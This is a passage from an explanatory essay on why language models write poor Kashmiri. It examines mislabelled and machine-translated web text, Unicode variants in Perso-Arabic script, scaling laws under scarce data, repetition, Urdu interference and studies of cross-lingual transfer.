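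How much of the text labelled Kashmiri is Urdu, Persian or gibberish therefore has to be inferred, and the answer probably differs by script. For Perso-Arabic, the closest comparison is Gilaki, a small language of northern Iran that shares its script and many words with Persian, much as Kashmiri does with Urdu. Kashmiri should be somewhat easier to recognise because of its vowel marks, but Malik and Nissar found that web writers often leave them out. Software may also remove them. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues deleted all "non-word characters" before running the detectors, a common step that made the detectors more robust. In Python, the usual language for such work, the standard pattern for non-word characters includes Arabic vowel marks, so a pipeline that uses it would delete the best clue that a page is in Kashmiri. Most pages labelled Kashmiri in this script could plausibly be Urdu or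 Persian.

Far fewer people write Kashmiri in Devanagari, and it has the same problem with Hindi, which has 22 million pages in FineWeb2. Detectors probably do worst on Roman Kashmiri, because its writers spell by ear and there is no settled spelling to learn. Kreutzer and colleagues found that corpora of romanised text were among the poorest of all. In one collection, every sampled Urdu line in Perso-Arabic script was acceptable, but only 0.5% of those in Roman letters were. If Kashmir Times is right that most Kashmiri on the web is in Roman letters, detectors are weakest on the script used for most of the text.

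An audit of the Kashmiri labels would take little time. A sample of 100 lines is enough to estimate a share near one half to within about ten percentage points, and even the most laborious samples took Kreutzer's volunteers only two hours. Anyone who reads Urdu could pick out the Urdu pages, but it would take a Kashmiri reader to judge whether the remaining text has its vowel marks in the right places.

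### Machine translation and small Wikipedias

A model can learn to write badly even from text in the right language. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) examined web text that exists in many languages at once. They concluded from the poor quality of the translations that machines had probably produced them. Such text made up a large fraction of all web text in lower-resource languages. The originals seemed to be low-quality English content that had been translated in bulk. The inference about machine translation is reasonable but not certain, since people also translate badly. The study also predates today's translation systems, which make fewer mistakes but are far more widely used.

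Kashmiri may have escaped the worst of this so far, because free translation into Kashmiri is so recent. That protection won't last. Services such as Kashmiri.ai make it easy to fill a website with Kashmiri that no Kashmiri speaker has read, and the next crawl will collect it. (Developers also machine-translate text deliberately for training, but they at least know where it came from.)

Small Wikipedias matter more than their size suggests, because corpus builders treat Wikipedia as a sample of good text. Errors in their articles can return to Wikipedia through models trained on them. An enthusiast who doesn't speak the language posts machine-translated articles. Developers use those articles to train language detectors and compile lists of common words, and web crawls collect the articles themselves. Another enthusiast then uses a model trained on the resulting corpus to translate more articles.

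Penedo and colleagues ran into part of this loop with Dagbani, a language of Ghana with about a million native speakers. Their pipeline produced two terabytes of supposedly Dagbani text, as much as for some of the world's biggest languages. Most of it was English and German. The common-word filter should have removed this text, but its list of Dagbani words was full of English ones. The team had compiled the list from the Dagbani Wikipedia, where many articles were copies of English ones not yet translated. They suspect that the same articles had also caused GlotLID to mislabel the text as Dagbani. After they removed the English articles and made a new list, the filter removed more than 99% of the text.

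Untranslated English is easier to detect than bad machine translation. A bad machine translation into Dagbani consists mostly of real Dagbani words, so it would pass the detector, the common-word filter and the list of distinctive words, and only someone who reads Dagbani would notice anything wrong. The Dagbani case also covers only how text gets from Wikipedia into the corpus, not how a trained model's output gets back into Wikipedia. It would be prudent to have a Kashmiri speaker check the Kashmiri Wikipedia before anyone uses it to build a filter.

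### Letters that look alike

Some damage is invisible even to a native reader. Unicode gives separate numbers to letters that look the same in some positions, and it sometimes allows a letter with a mark to be either one character or two. Doctor, Gutkin and colleagues (2022), in *Graphemic Normalization of the Perso-Arabic Script*, show six ways to store رئيس, the Arabic word for "leader". The first and last letters are always the same, and only the middle varies:

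| Characters in the middle of the word | On screen | Does standard Unicode normalization repair it? |
|---|---|---|
| yeh with hamza above, yeh | correct | nothing to repair |
| yeh, hamza above, yeh | identical | yes |
| alef maksura, hamza above, yeh | identical | no |
| yeh with hamza above, Farsi yeh | identical | no |
| Farsi yeh, hamza above, yeh | extra dots | no |
| Farsi yeh, hamza above, Farsi yeh | extra dots | no |

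A program that compares characters treats these six versions as different words. If a word occurs sixty times in a corpus, a model may get ten examples of each version instead of sixty of one. This is a serious waste for a language with only five million words to learn from. For the same reason, two copies of the same poem may not count as duplicates, and a page may fail a word filter because its author used a different keyboard. Doctor and colleagues found that keyboards and font converters often substitute a similar letter from another language when the right one is missing. Kashmiri is especially prone to this because Unicode lacked some of its characters for years.

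Normalization means rewriting text so that each word has only one encoding. The standard Unicode procedure fixes just one of the five variants above. The others need language-specific rules, because a mistake in one language can be correct in another, as with Farsi yeh, which is wrong in Arabic but right in Persian. Waw followed by the mark damma looks exactly like a single letter that Uyghur and Kazakh use for a vowel, and merging the two makes sense for those languages. In Kashmiri, damma is the short *u* of *gagur* and waw can be the consonant *v*, so the same rule would fuse a consonant and the vowel after it into a letter from another alphabet. Cruder tools that delete all marks would damage Kashmiri much as the old InPage converters did.

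Doctor and colleagues also tested whether normalization helps by training translation systems and statistical language models on text with and without it in eight languages, including Kashmiri. Normalization improved performance in most conditions for all eight, by more than chance would explain. This is rare evidence from Kashmiri itself that the quality of the text affects performance even when the words stay the same. However, their language models were much simpler than the models behind ChatGPT, which might handle variant spellings better because they are trained on much more text.

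### How much a model loses

An audit can show that text is bad, but not how much worse a model becomes when trained on it. The harm depends partly on how developers use the language labels. In ordinary pretraining, the model sees the text without labels, so Urdu pages mislabelled as Kashmiri just add a little more Urdu and do little harm. They become harmful if developers repeat the text labelled as Kashmiri ten times to make up for its small size, or use it to build a tokenizer's vocabulary. They also make the model's Kashmiri training data look larger than it is.

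Wrong labels harm translation models more directly, because these models learn to produce whatever text is tagged with the requested language. If nine-tenths of the text tagged as Kashmiri is Urdu, the model will learn to usually produce Urdu when asked for Kashmiri. Mislabelling could explain some of the drift into Urdu that people complain about, at least in translation.

Kreutzer and colleagues compared their audit with the scores of a 124-language translation model trained partly on two of the audited collections. They could match 21 languages, and for these they computed rank correlations, where 1 means two lists are in the same order and 0 means they are unrelated. Scores for translation into English had a correlation of 0.44 with the share of good sentences, 0.66 with the amount of text, and 0.73 with their product, which is roughly the amount of good text. The ordering makes sense,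 though with 21 languages the gap between 0.66 and 0.73 means little. Languages with a lot of good text also tend to have other advantages, such as related languages with a lot of text in the same training set.

Penedo and colleagues ran many experiments, which give more convincing evidence. They trained models with 1.46 billion parameters, each on a single language, and changed only how the text was cleaned, keeping the architecture, tokenizer and number of training tokens the same. They averaged scores on comprehension, knowledge and reasoning questions, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Models trained on fully cleaned text scored higher than models trained on text that had only gone through language identification in all six languages with detailed results. The score rose from 11.1 to 13.1 in Thai and from 18.3 to 23.6 in French. Removing duplicates did little by itself,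 and most of the gain came from the filters and the extra copies of good pages.

Swahili is the most relevant case because it was one of the two languages with the least text in the experiments. A model trained on every page that GlotLID had labelled Swahili scored 8.8. When the 70% of pages with the lowest GlotLID confidence scores were dropped, the model's score rose to 11.6. Scores in this series varied by about a point for no obvious reason, so a rise of 2.8 is probably real. Dropping doubtful pages did not help in Hindi, where the labels are presumably more reliable.

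These results support the data explanation, because the model design stayed the same throughout. They are limited as evidence about Kashmiri in two ways. The tests are mostly multiple-choice, and a model can pick the right answer without being able to write a grammatical sentence. Each model was also trained for a single language, so every page in the wrong language replaced one in the right language. Stray pages would matter less in a model trained on a hundred languages.

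Cleaning also removes good text, and a small language has little of it. Kreutzer and colleagues tried a stronger language detector on the worst corpora in one collection. The typical share of text in the right language rose from 13.8% to 43.9%, but the detector also removed 77.5% of the good sentences. The Lingala corpus went from 8% correct to 80% and shrank from 22,000 sentences to 3,000. A filter that strict would leave about 640 of the 2,850 Kashmiri pages in the hypothetical crawl. At 500 words a page, that is about 320,000 words, fewer than the Indian government's staff typed in by hand.

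## Why too little text produces incoherent sentences

Stricter filtering leaves less Kashmiri text to train on. Researchers have a formula for how much such a shortage worsens a model's predictions, but it gives only an average per token. Explaining why the model writes incoherent sentences takes several more steps, some of which are arithmetic, some based on experiments in other languages, and some conjecture.

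### The scaling law

The formula comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), a study best known for a model called Chinchilla. The team trained more than 400 models of different sizes on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens and fitted one equation to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the average penalty per token, the same −ln p that training reduces. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants the team estimated from the training runs.

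- E is the unpredictability of language itself. After "He sent you to", even a perfect model could not be sure that the next word is "Jammu".
- A/N^α is the cost of having too few parameters to represent the patterns in the language.
- B/D^β is the cost of having too little text to learn those patterns from.

A bigger model shrinks A/N^α towards zero but does not change B/D^β, which does not depend on N, so even an infinitely large model would have a loss of E + B/D^β. The table below uses the 2022 estimates (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.339, B = 410.7, β = 0.285) and starts from the 12.13 million tokens of *KS-PRET-5M*. The last column expresses L as the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model just as uncertain.

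| Parameters | Training tokens | A/N^α | B/D^β | L | Equally likely tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 12.13 million | 0.36 | 3.94 | 5.99 | 400 |
| 100 billion | 12.13 million | 0.08 | 3.94 | 5.71 | 300 |
| 1 billion | 1.213 billion | 0.36 | 1.06 | 3.11 | 23 |

Training on a hundred times more text helps far more than using a hundred times more parameters, which helps only a little. The exact numbers are not very reliable, though, because they come mainly from English and twelve million tokens is far below the range the team tested. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the fit, also found that the original estimates of E and β were off.

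Adding the terms together is also an assumption. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found that the equation is least accurate when model size and text are badly out of balance, as when a huge model is trained on a little Kashmiri. Their corrected version is L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E, where k is another fitted constant. It predicts losses better, but (B/D^β)^k remains even for an infinitely large model, so increasing model size can't remove the loss caused by scarce text.

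Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing this prediction directly in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. They trained models of increasing size on only 200 million tokens of web text. With standard settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then raised the weight decay, a setting that keeps pulling parameters towards zero and so discourages memorising, to as much as 30 times the usual value. With this change, the loss fell steadily as model size increased, but towards a floor of 3.43. The 2022 equation gives 3.47 for an infinite model and the same amount of text. The match is partly luck, since the two teams used different text and Kim and colleagues let their models read it many times.

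The floor depends on the training method. The team trained several larger models separately and averaged their predictions. They estimated that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to do equally well. The training method is a design choice, so this result suggests that design matters as well as data. If the gain carried over to Kashmiri, five million words would produce the results that the standard method gets from about 26 million. That would help, but it would still leave Kashmiri far behind Hindi.

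### Why the cost falls so slowly

With β at 0.285, a developer needs about eleven times as much text to halve B/D^β. Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, derives this kind of slow decline from the rarity of most words. His toy example is a text made only of statements such as "fact 7 is true" or "fact 912 is false". A model has to guess the first time it meets a fact, but can get it right afterwards. Common facts appear early, while rarer ones continue to appear for the first time at an ever lower rate, so the penalty for guessing shrinks but never disappears.

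This proof is about idealised sources of text, and it gives the right shape of curve but not the right exponent. With a common estimate of how fast new information appears in real text, the exponent is about 0.2, whereas one well-known set of experiments found 0.095.

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts the scaling-law exponent from two measurable properties of a text. The prediction matched the results from models trained on two English collections. One property is how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens as the distance between them grows. The other is how much a longer stretch of preceding text helps to predict the next token.

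The first property suggests why a shortage of text would damage sentences more than phrases. A model can detect a strong link between neighbouring words from a few dozen examples, but it needs many more to distinguish a weak link between distant words from chance. In *temy suuzu-kh tsi jom* ("He sent you to Jammu"), a model might learn from little text that *temy* often comes before a past-tense verb. The form of the object is harder to learn because it depends on both the tense and the person of the subject, and each combination is rarer than its parts. We would expect a model trained on little text to write sentences in which neighbouring words fit together but the whole is incoherent. We infer this from English results, and nobody has tested it in Kashmiri.

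### Reading the same text again

A developer who runs out of Kashmiri can let the model read it again. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, did the classic experiments on this. Up to four passes over the same text were nearly as good as new text: a large model that read 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that read 178 billion different tokens once. After about 16 passes, further reading added very little. They described this with a formula for effective data:

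D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of extra passes, and R* is a constant of about 15. However large R becomes, D′ cannot exceed 16 times U. For *KS-PRET-5M*, the ceiling is 194 million tokens. At that ceiling, B/D^β would fall from 3.94 to 1.79.

Later work shows this is too optimistic, because the formula cannot represent a model that gets worse with more passes. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) return to the 2022 equation, count every repeated token in D, and add a penalty, which in its simplest form is P·R·N/U, with P a fitted constant. The penalty rises with the number of extra passes (R) and the size of the model (N), and falls with the amount of different text (U). They then trained the models that each formula recommended for the same computing budget and 500 million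 different tokens. The model their formula recommended, with 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, had a perplexity of 17.7, which is equivalent to choosing among 17.7 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. The model the older formula recommended, with 950 million parameters and seven passes, had a perplexity of 19.3.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition by comparing each model with one trained on fresh text. A token on its second reading was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after four to ten passes, and the drop took more passes in models trained on more tokens per parameter. In about a quarter of the cases they could check, the model trained on its text repeatedly was worse than one trained on it once.

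Chai and Xiong also estimate that 500 million different tokens can support a model of about 164 million parameters trained for five passes over the data, beyond which more computing makes the results worse. Scaled down to *KS-PRET-5M*, which is far outside the range they tested, this gives a model of only a few million parameters. The limit depends partly on the training method. Chai and Xiong used one method throughout, whereas Kim and colleagues adjusted theirs to the size of the model and kept getting better results well past this point.

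These experiments all use a single pool of text, but a commercial model is trained on Kashmiri mixed with trillions of tokens of other languages. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, studied such mixtures in more than 2,000 training runs. They simulated scarcity by limiting German to as little as 50 million tokens, and mixed it with fresh English. The best number of passes over the German text rose to between 15 and 20, and the results for French and Swahili were similar. The fresh English apparently keeps the model from memorising the repeated text.

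So Kashmiri text can probably be repeated usefully for more than the four passes the old rule allows. But even twenty passes over *KS-PRET-5M* come to only 243 million tokens, or 0.02% of a training run of 1.1 trillion. Forecasts of the loss for such heavily repeated languages are also unreliable. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), which covers models of up to 200 languages, tested several formulas on a larger model than those used to fit them. The most refined formula, which allows for repetition among other things, still had a large typical error of 0.17 in predicting the loss, compared with 0.28 for the simplest.

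### Words the model has never seen

A loss of 5 or 6 is hard to picture as a sentence, and counting rare words gives a more concrete idea. Malik and Nissar found 140,063 word forms that occur exactly once among the 5,090,244 words of *KS-PRET-5M*. Take any one of the five million words out of the collection and ask whether the same form occurs anywhere else. For 140,063 of them it does not. If the next Kashmiri text is of the same kind, the chance that any given word in it is a form missing from the collection should therefore be about

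140,063 / 5,090,244 = 0.0275

or 2.8%. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate. A sentence of 20 words would contain at least one unseen form with probability

1 − (1 − 0.0275)^20 = 0.43

About 43% of the 20-word sentences a Kashmiri author might write would include a word that does not appear in this training collection.

The figure is rough. Spelling variants and conversion errors inflate it because they count as separate forms. If half of the 140,063 forms were such variants or errors, the share of sentences would drop to 24%. The calculation also treats words as independent, but rare words cluster, as in a poem or a report full of place names, so fewer sentences contain one and some contain several. The figure could also be too low, because the estimate only holds for text with the same mix of genres. When the collection grew from three million words to five, with more journalism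 and scholarship, 8% of the added words were new forms. A speech about the state budget might well contain more than 2.8% new forms.

A model can sometimes produce a word form it has never seen. Models work with pieces of words, and one that has learned a stem and an ending can join them, much as an English speaker can write "unfriended" without having read it. This reduces the problem, but only if the model has seen enough examples of the ending with other stems. Otherwise, it probably falls back on a form it has seen, perhaps with the wrong case or gender. This fallback is conjecture, though it would produce the kind of grammatical errors that people report.

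### Learning from inconsistent vowel marks

Suppose that a Kashmiri word needs a vowel mark, and that 60% of its occurrences in the training text omit it. If the model gives the unmarked spelling a probability of q, its average penalty for this choice is

−0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

which is smallest when q is 0.6. Training therefore pushes the model to copy the proportions in the text. A program that always picks the likeliest spelling will never write the mark. A program that picks at random according to the probabilities, as chatbots usually do, will write it 40% of the time. With five such words in a sentence, chosen independently, 91% of sentences would mix marked and unmarked spellings.

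More text of the same kind would not help, because the proportions would stay at 60 to 40 and even a perfect model would incur an average penalty of 0.67 on every such choice. In the scaling law, this penalty is part of E, which only more consistent text can reduce, not more parameters or more tokens.

Real models are partly protected because they take the preceding words into account. If the unmarked spellings come from websites and the marked ones from books, a model can learn two styles and stick to whichever one a text begins in. This protection fails when writers are inconsistent within a text, or when conversion software has dropped some of the marks. It also cannot restore distinctions that unmarked text has lost, such as the one between *gagur* and *gagar*. Malik and Nissar write that web text without marks cannot teach a model where to put them, but they do not test this.

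Measurements from other languages confirm that this inconsistency exists, but not how it affects models. In *Neurograf v1*, Rotaru (2026) found that 20.8% of a 92-billion-word Romanian collection had essentially no diacritics. Without them, *fată* ("a girl") and *fata* ("the girl") are spelled the same, and *mamă* ("mother") appears in the collection as both *mamă* and *mama*. A model has to learn that leaving out the mark usually doesn't change the meaning, and also learn where it does. Rotaru regards this as one of the biggest avoidable defects in Romanian web text, but could not separate its effect on the models from that of other factors. He also tried to dilute the bad text by including Wikipedia ten times, but Wikipedia was so small that this barely changed the mixture. Strict filtering worked better. The most carefully filtered part of the collection had no unmarked pages, though it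 made up only 8% of the words.

*Towards English* (2026), a study of legal translation into Mizo, a language of north-east India, lists 159 words that occur both with and without a circumflex. It leaves open whether developers should strip such marks before training. Stripping them from Kashmiri would make the spelling consistent, but words that differ only in these marks would then be spelled the same.

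### How Urdu fills the gaps

Because written Kashmiri and Urdu have so much in common, matching the proportions in the training text can also pull a model from one language into the other. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 times as much Urdu as Kashmiri, and a sentence opens with words equally common in both. The model should give Urdu a probability of 99.9%, because 1,000 such openings continued in Urdu for every one that continued in Kashmiri. If the next word is 10,000 times more common in Kashmiri text than in Urdu text, the odds become ten to one in favour of Kashmiri, but Urdu still has a probability of 9%. If the model then happens to pick an equally distinctive Urdu word, the odds return to 1,000 to one in favour of Urdu.

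The numbers are invented, but the calculation follows Bayes' rule, and a model that predicted perfectly would behave this way. A request for Kashmiri shifts the odds toward Kashmiri, and so does a letter or vowel mark that Urdu never uses. Text written without those marks lacks this evidence, which is another reason it does harm.

There is some evidence that models waver like this between other languages. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) examined Qwen3-8B, a fairly small Chinese model, at points where a token from the wrong language was among the likely candidates. That token ranked first 57% of the time, yet a token in the right language was almost always in the top three. The model had suitable words available but gave them too little probability. The paper proposes blocking tokens from the unwanted language, which would be hard to do here because Urdu and Kashmiri share many tokens.

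A bigger related language can also affect how a model interprets a word. *DeepSEA* (2026), a set of tests for Southeast Asian languages, includes maths problems in Ilocano, a language of the Philippines. In several wrong answers, the models had apparently given an Ilocano word the meaning of a similar word in a bigger related language, and so brought physical health into the problem. This was not the main type of error.

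For Kashmiri itself, there is only a hypothesis from Iqbal and colleagues, who suspect that a text-recognition model first trained on Urdu will fill in an unclear letter with whatever is most frequent in Urdu. An earlier model of theirs, adapted from Arabic, often misplaced short vowels, but they acknowledge that they have not isolated the cause. In the Urdu stories in *Multilingual in Name Only?*, errors cluster on features that English lacks, such as the ergative case and gender agreement. This could reflect a similar influence of English on Urdu, but these features may simply be harder to learn.

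One wrong word can then lead to more, because a model predicts each word from those it has already written. Suppose it writes *su* for "he" where the past tense needs *temy*, and goes on with *suuzu-kh* ("sent"). Kashmiri writers rarely put those two together, so the training text has few examples of what comes next. If each word has a 2% chance of being wrong, a third of 20-word sentences will contain an error, and those sentences will average 1.2 errors. If the first error raises the chance for each later word to 10%, that average rises to 2.0. Models can also recover from a mistake, especially when the rest of the sentence is clear, but how often they do so in Kashmiri is unknown.

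### A model that already has other languages

The main objection to applying the scaling law to Kashmiri is that a large model has already been trained on trillions of tokens about people, cities and rats, and has learned from other languages that a story keeps to its subject. A formula for a single language doesn't account for this, so it overstates how much Kashmiri text the model needs.

Newer formulas try to correct for it. *ATLAS* (2025) adds a term for help from other languages, which earlier multilingual formulas had limited to languages of the same family. Sedova and colleagues add the two kinds of text together:

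D_eff = (1 − h)·D_total + τ·D_T

Here D_total is the total number of tokens the model is trained on, h is the share of them in the scarce language, D_T is the amount of scarce-language text after discounting for repetition, and τ is the value of a scarce-language token relative to an English one. English tokens count as effective data even though the aim is to predict German.

How much this matters for Kashmiri depends on the exchange rate, and small changes in it make a huge difference. The figures below assume a trillion tokens in other languages and again borrow the 2022 constants:

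| Worth of one foreign token, in Kashmiri tokens | Foreign text is equivalent to | B/D^β |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 3.9 |
| 1/10,000 | 100 million Kashmiri tokens | 2.1 |
| 1/1,000 | 1 billion Kashmiri tokens | 1.1 |

Experiments on transfer between languages show that the rate is above zero for many pairs, but a single rate is too crude for Kashmiri. A model can learn from English that a rat chased with a broom will probably hide. It can learn from Urdu names, shared vocabulary and even the idea that the subject of a past-tense verb changes its form. But neither language contains the word *temy* or the vowel that turns *gagur* into *gagür*. The objection is strong against the claim that a model needs billions of Kashmiri words to write a sensible story, but much weaker against the Good–Turing estimate, because most of the missing forms exist only in Kashmiri.

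If this is right, a large multilingual model should mainly make mistakes in word forms, word order and vowel marks, while a model trained only on Kashmiri should also write incoherently. The little evidence available fits this. Malik's complaints about leading models concern grammar, vocabulary and diacritics, whereas Faizaniqbal's Kashmiri-only model is weak in meaning. However, that weakness could also be due to the model's small size.

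## Experiments that vary the training text and keep the model design

Researchers can separate the effect of scarce text from that of a small model by training small models on English, some with as little text as there is for Kashmiri and others with far more. In *Goldfish*, Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2024) trained 1,154 small Transformers, each on one of 350 languages, including English.

### English with as little text as Kashmiri

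The team used datasets of several sizes and let each model read its text ten times. They then had the English models continue the words "Goldfish are":

| English text | Approximate tokens | Continuation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 megabytes | 1 million | "a few years of the most of the most of the most", and so on |
| 10 megabytes | 2 million | "a great way to the best way" |
| 100 megabytes | 20 million | "a great way to get your fish in the wild." |
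| 1 gigabyte | 200 million | "a species of fish that are found in the sea." |

Only the last would pass for something a person wrote, although goldfish live in fresh water.

Kashmiri can't go straight into this table, because Arabic letters take up more bytes than Roman ones, and Devanagari letters, at three bytes each, take up more still. The byte premium of a language is the number of bytes it needs for a text, divided by the number English needs for the same content. *A Bit of a Problem* (2024) gives Kashmiri a premium of 1.78 in Perso-Arabic script and 2.53 in Devanagari. *KS-PRET-5M* takes up nearly 50 megabytes, so it holds about as much as 27 megabytes of English. (This is approximate, since every vowel mark costs two more bytes and some writers leave the marks out.)

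That puts Kashmiri between the second and third rows, where English is only just becoming grammatical. A shortage of text is therefore enough on its own to make a single-language model incoherent, even in English. This is the most direct support so far for the data explanation, but it rests on one prompt and one continuation per model. The models also picked the most likely token every time, which encourages repetition. The team varied more than the text, too. They used a model with 39 million parameters for the two smallest datasets and one with 125 million for the others, and they trained each tokenizer on the same text as its model. The difference in size probably matters little, because larger models do no better on so little text, but a poor tokenizer could still make Kashmiri output worse.

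Chang and colleagues also compared their models with much larger ones trained on less text in the language in question. BLOOM, a multilingual model from 2022 with 7.1 billion parameters, was trained on only 0.07 megabytes of Akan, a language of Ghana. The team's own Akan dataset was equivalent to about 50 megabytes of English. The small models predicted text better than BLOOM in 32 of the 46 languages they could compare, and even a simple table of which token tends to follow which beat BLOOM in 20. BLOOM's size clearly did not make up for the missing text, though today's models are far better than BLOOM. The amount of text doesn't explain the whole difference, because a single-language model also doesn't have to share its parameters with other languages.

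The collection includes Kashmiri only in Devanagari script, with an amount of text equivalent to 7 megabytes of English. When a test required a model of Kashmiri in Perso-Arabic script, the team used the Urdu model instead.

### Complicated words and unequal counts

The byte premium is also relevant to the old suspicion that languages with many word forms are harder for a model to learn. Linguists call a language agglutinative if each part of a word has one function, as in Turkish, which has separate endings for plural and case. In a fusional language, one part may have several functions. Kashmiri has features of both types. *Temy* combines "he" with the ergative case, while *suuzu-kh* has a separate ending for "you".

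Arnett and Bergen (2024), in *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, confirmed in several ways that models do worse in agglutinative languages than in fusional ones. One test used 1,989 small models, each trained on a set number of tokens in one language. Tokenizers found the boundaries between meaningful pieces of words more often in agglutinative languages (66.3% of the time) than in fusional ones (53.3%), so badly placed cuts are unlikely to explain the gap. Agglutinative text needed only 3.5% more tokens for the same content, and this difference had no clear relation to how well the models predicted text. A measure of how evenly the tokenizers use their vocabularies explained a small part of the gap.

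The remaining possible explanation for the gap was the amount of training text. The first set of models were trained on equal numbers of tokens, without adjusting for how many bytes each language needs to express the same content. Arnett and Bergen therefore tested the Goldfish models, whose datasets are adjusted for this difference, known as the byte premium. Average perplexity was 143.6 in agglutinative languages and 132.6 in fusional ones, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

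They conclude that no language is harder or easier for a model because of how it builds words. This goes a bit far, because a gap of 8% remains. The gap is not statistically significant, so chance could have produced it, but that does not rule out a real difference. The Goldfish models also differ from the earlier ones in size, tokenizers and sources of text, so the byte premium may not explain all of the improvement. *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (2025) examines the many complications of this kind in such comparisons.

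Still, Kashmiri's word forms in themselves are unlikely to be a large part of the problem. The byte premium isn't a large part of it either, because it makes file sizes overstate the amount of Kashmiri text by a factor of less than two, whereas Hindi has thousands of times as much text as Kashmiri.

### How far other languages can stand in

Text in other languages makes up for some of the shortage, and Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023), in *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, measured how much. They first trained models on between 1 million and 1 billion tokens of a single language, for 252 languages. This gave them a curve of performance against amount of text. They then trained 8,454 more models on the same text with 10 million to 1 billion tokens from ten other languages mixed in. The tokenizer for the main language stayed the same throughout. For each mixed model, they read off the curve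 how much text in the main language alone would have produced the same result. These are the averages for their largest models, with the ten most similar languages mixed in:

| Text in the main language | Text in other languages | Equivalent change in main-language text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 10 million | almost none |
| 1 million tokens | 100 million | 33% more |
| 1 million tokens | 1 billion | 22% more |
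| 1 billion tokens | 1 billion | 63% less |

At best, adding 100 million tokens in similar languages helped as much as adding 330,000 in the main language, a ratio of about 300 to one. Adding ten times as much text from other languages helped slightly less, at about 4,500 to one, so any forecast that assumes a fixed ratio is unreliable. In the setting closest to *KS-PRET-5M*, with 10 million tokens in the main language, adding a billion tokens in other languages harmed performance in all but the largest models.

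Even the largest of these models have only about 45 million parameters. Their small size seems to explain much of the pattern, since the smaller ones gained less and lost more. A modern model with thousands of times as many parameters should benefit more from text in other languages. The study also includes Kashmiri only in the Devanagari script.

Text in similar languages helped more than text in dissimilar ones. Grammatical similarity mattered most, accounting for 24.2% of the variation in the results. Adding geography and shared vocabulary raised this only to 26.4%. Urdu text may therefore help Kashmiri less than their many shared words suggest, because the two languages have different word orders.

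*ATLAS* covers 774 training runs and models of up to 8 billion parameters. Its transfer score compares two models. One is trained on 42 billion tokens of a single language. The other is trained on equal amounts of that language and a second one until it predicts the first just as well. If this takes 84 billion tokens, the model still needed 42 billion in the first language, so the second didn't help and the score is 0. If it takes only 63 billion, the score is (84 − 63)/42 = 0.5. A negative score means the second language slowed learning of the first.

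The results are mostly discouraging, with an average score of −0.23 for pairs of languages that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, but Urdu and Pashto had clearly negative scores with every other language in the study. Urdu text could still improve a model's Kashmiri, because the scores describe models that had already processed 42 billion tokens of a language and had little left to gain from another. Models have far less Kashmiri text to learn from. Most of the scores are also estimates, since the team measured only 80 of the 1,444 pairs directly.

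*ATLAS* also reports that a developer who quadruples the number of languages can keep each at the same level with 32% less text per language, as long as the model has 40% more parameters. The best case in Chang and colleagues' 2023 experiments amounts to a 25% reduction. Reductions of this size are useful, but they do not come close to making up for the shortage of Kashmiri text.

These figures measure next-token prediction. In *Goldfish*, Chang and colleagues raise the possibility that reasoning carries over better, but their tests couldn't confirm or rule this out because all the models scored close to chance on reasoning questions. In a test of subject–verb agreement, their small models scored slightly higher on average than multilingual models of up to 1.7 billion parameters.

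*ATLAS* compared training a new model on a single language with continuing to train a multilingual model on that language. Starting from the multilingual model gave better results until training reached between 144 and 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. A developer would have to go through *KS-PRET-5M* almost 12,000 times to reach that point, so a multilingual model is the better starting point for Kashmiri.

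### Text written by machines

When people haven't written enough in a language, developers can have a machine write more. *BhashaKritika* (2025) describes 540 billion tokens of such text in ten Indian languages. Five methods produced the text, using translation and models that write new passages from Indian documents, set topics and descriptions of imaginary people. The output was best when the instructions were in English and the source text was in the Indian language. The paper reports that training runs confirmed the text was useful, but it relies on automatic checks of quality. The approach also requires a model that already writes each language well, and developers are still trying to build one for Kashmiri.

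Translated text can fill gaps in Kashmiri training data on chemistry and public administration, and it comes as whole documents with the sentences in order. But a model trained on it also learns the translation's clumsy phrasing and errors. For example, a word-for-word translation of "he is pulling your leg" may be grammatical Kashmiri but lose the idiom's meaning. Multiple-choice benchmarks tend to measure the benefits of translated text but not these problems.

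*In-Place Indic Tokenizer Expansion and Continual Pretraining of Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B* (2026) describes further training of a 30-billion-parameter model on about 1.27 trillion tokens. Its developers gave machine translations and rewrites less weight in the first stage and left them out of the next, which used only high-quality text. This choice suggests that they doubted the quality of such text, but it doesn't show how much harm the text does. They also found that raising the share of Indian languages to 60% did not improve average performance in those languages, though the average could hide a gain in the smallest ones. Even so, a larger share of the training doesn't guarantee better results, especially if the added text is weaker or repeated.

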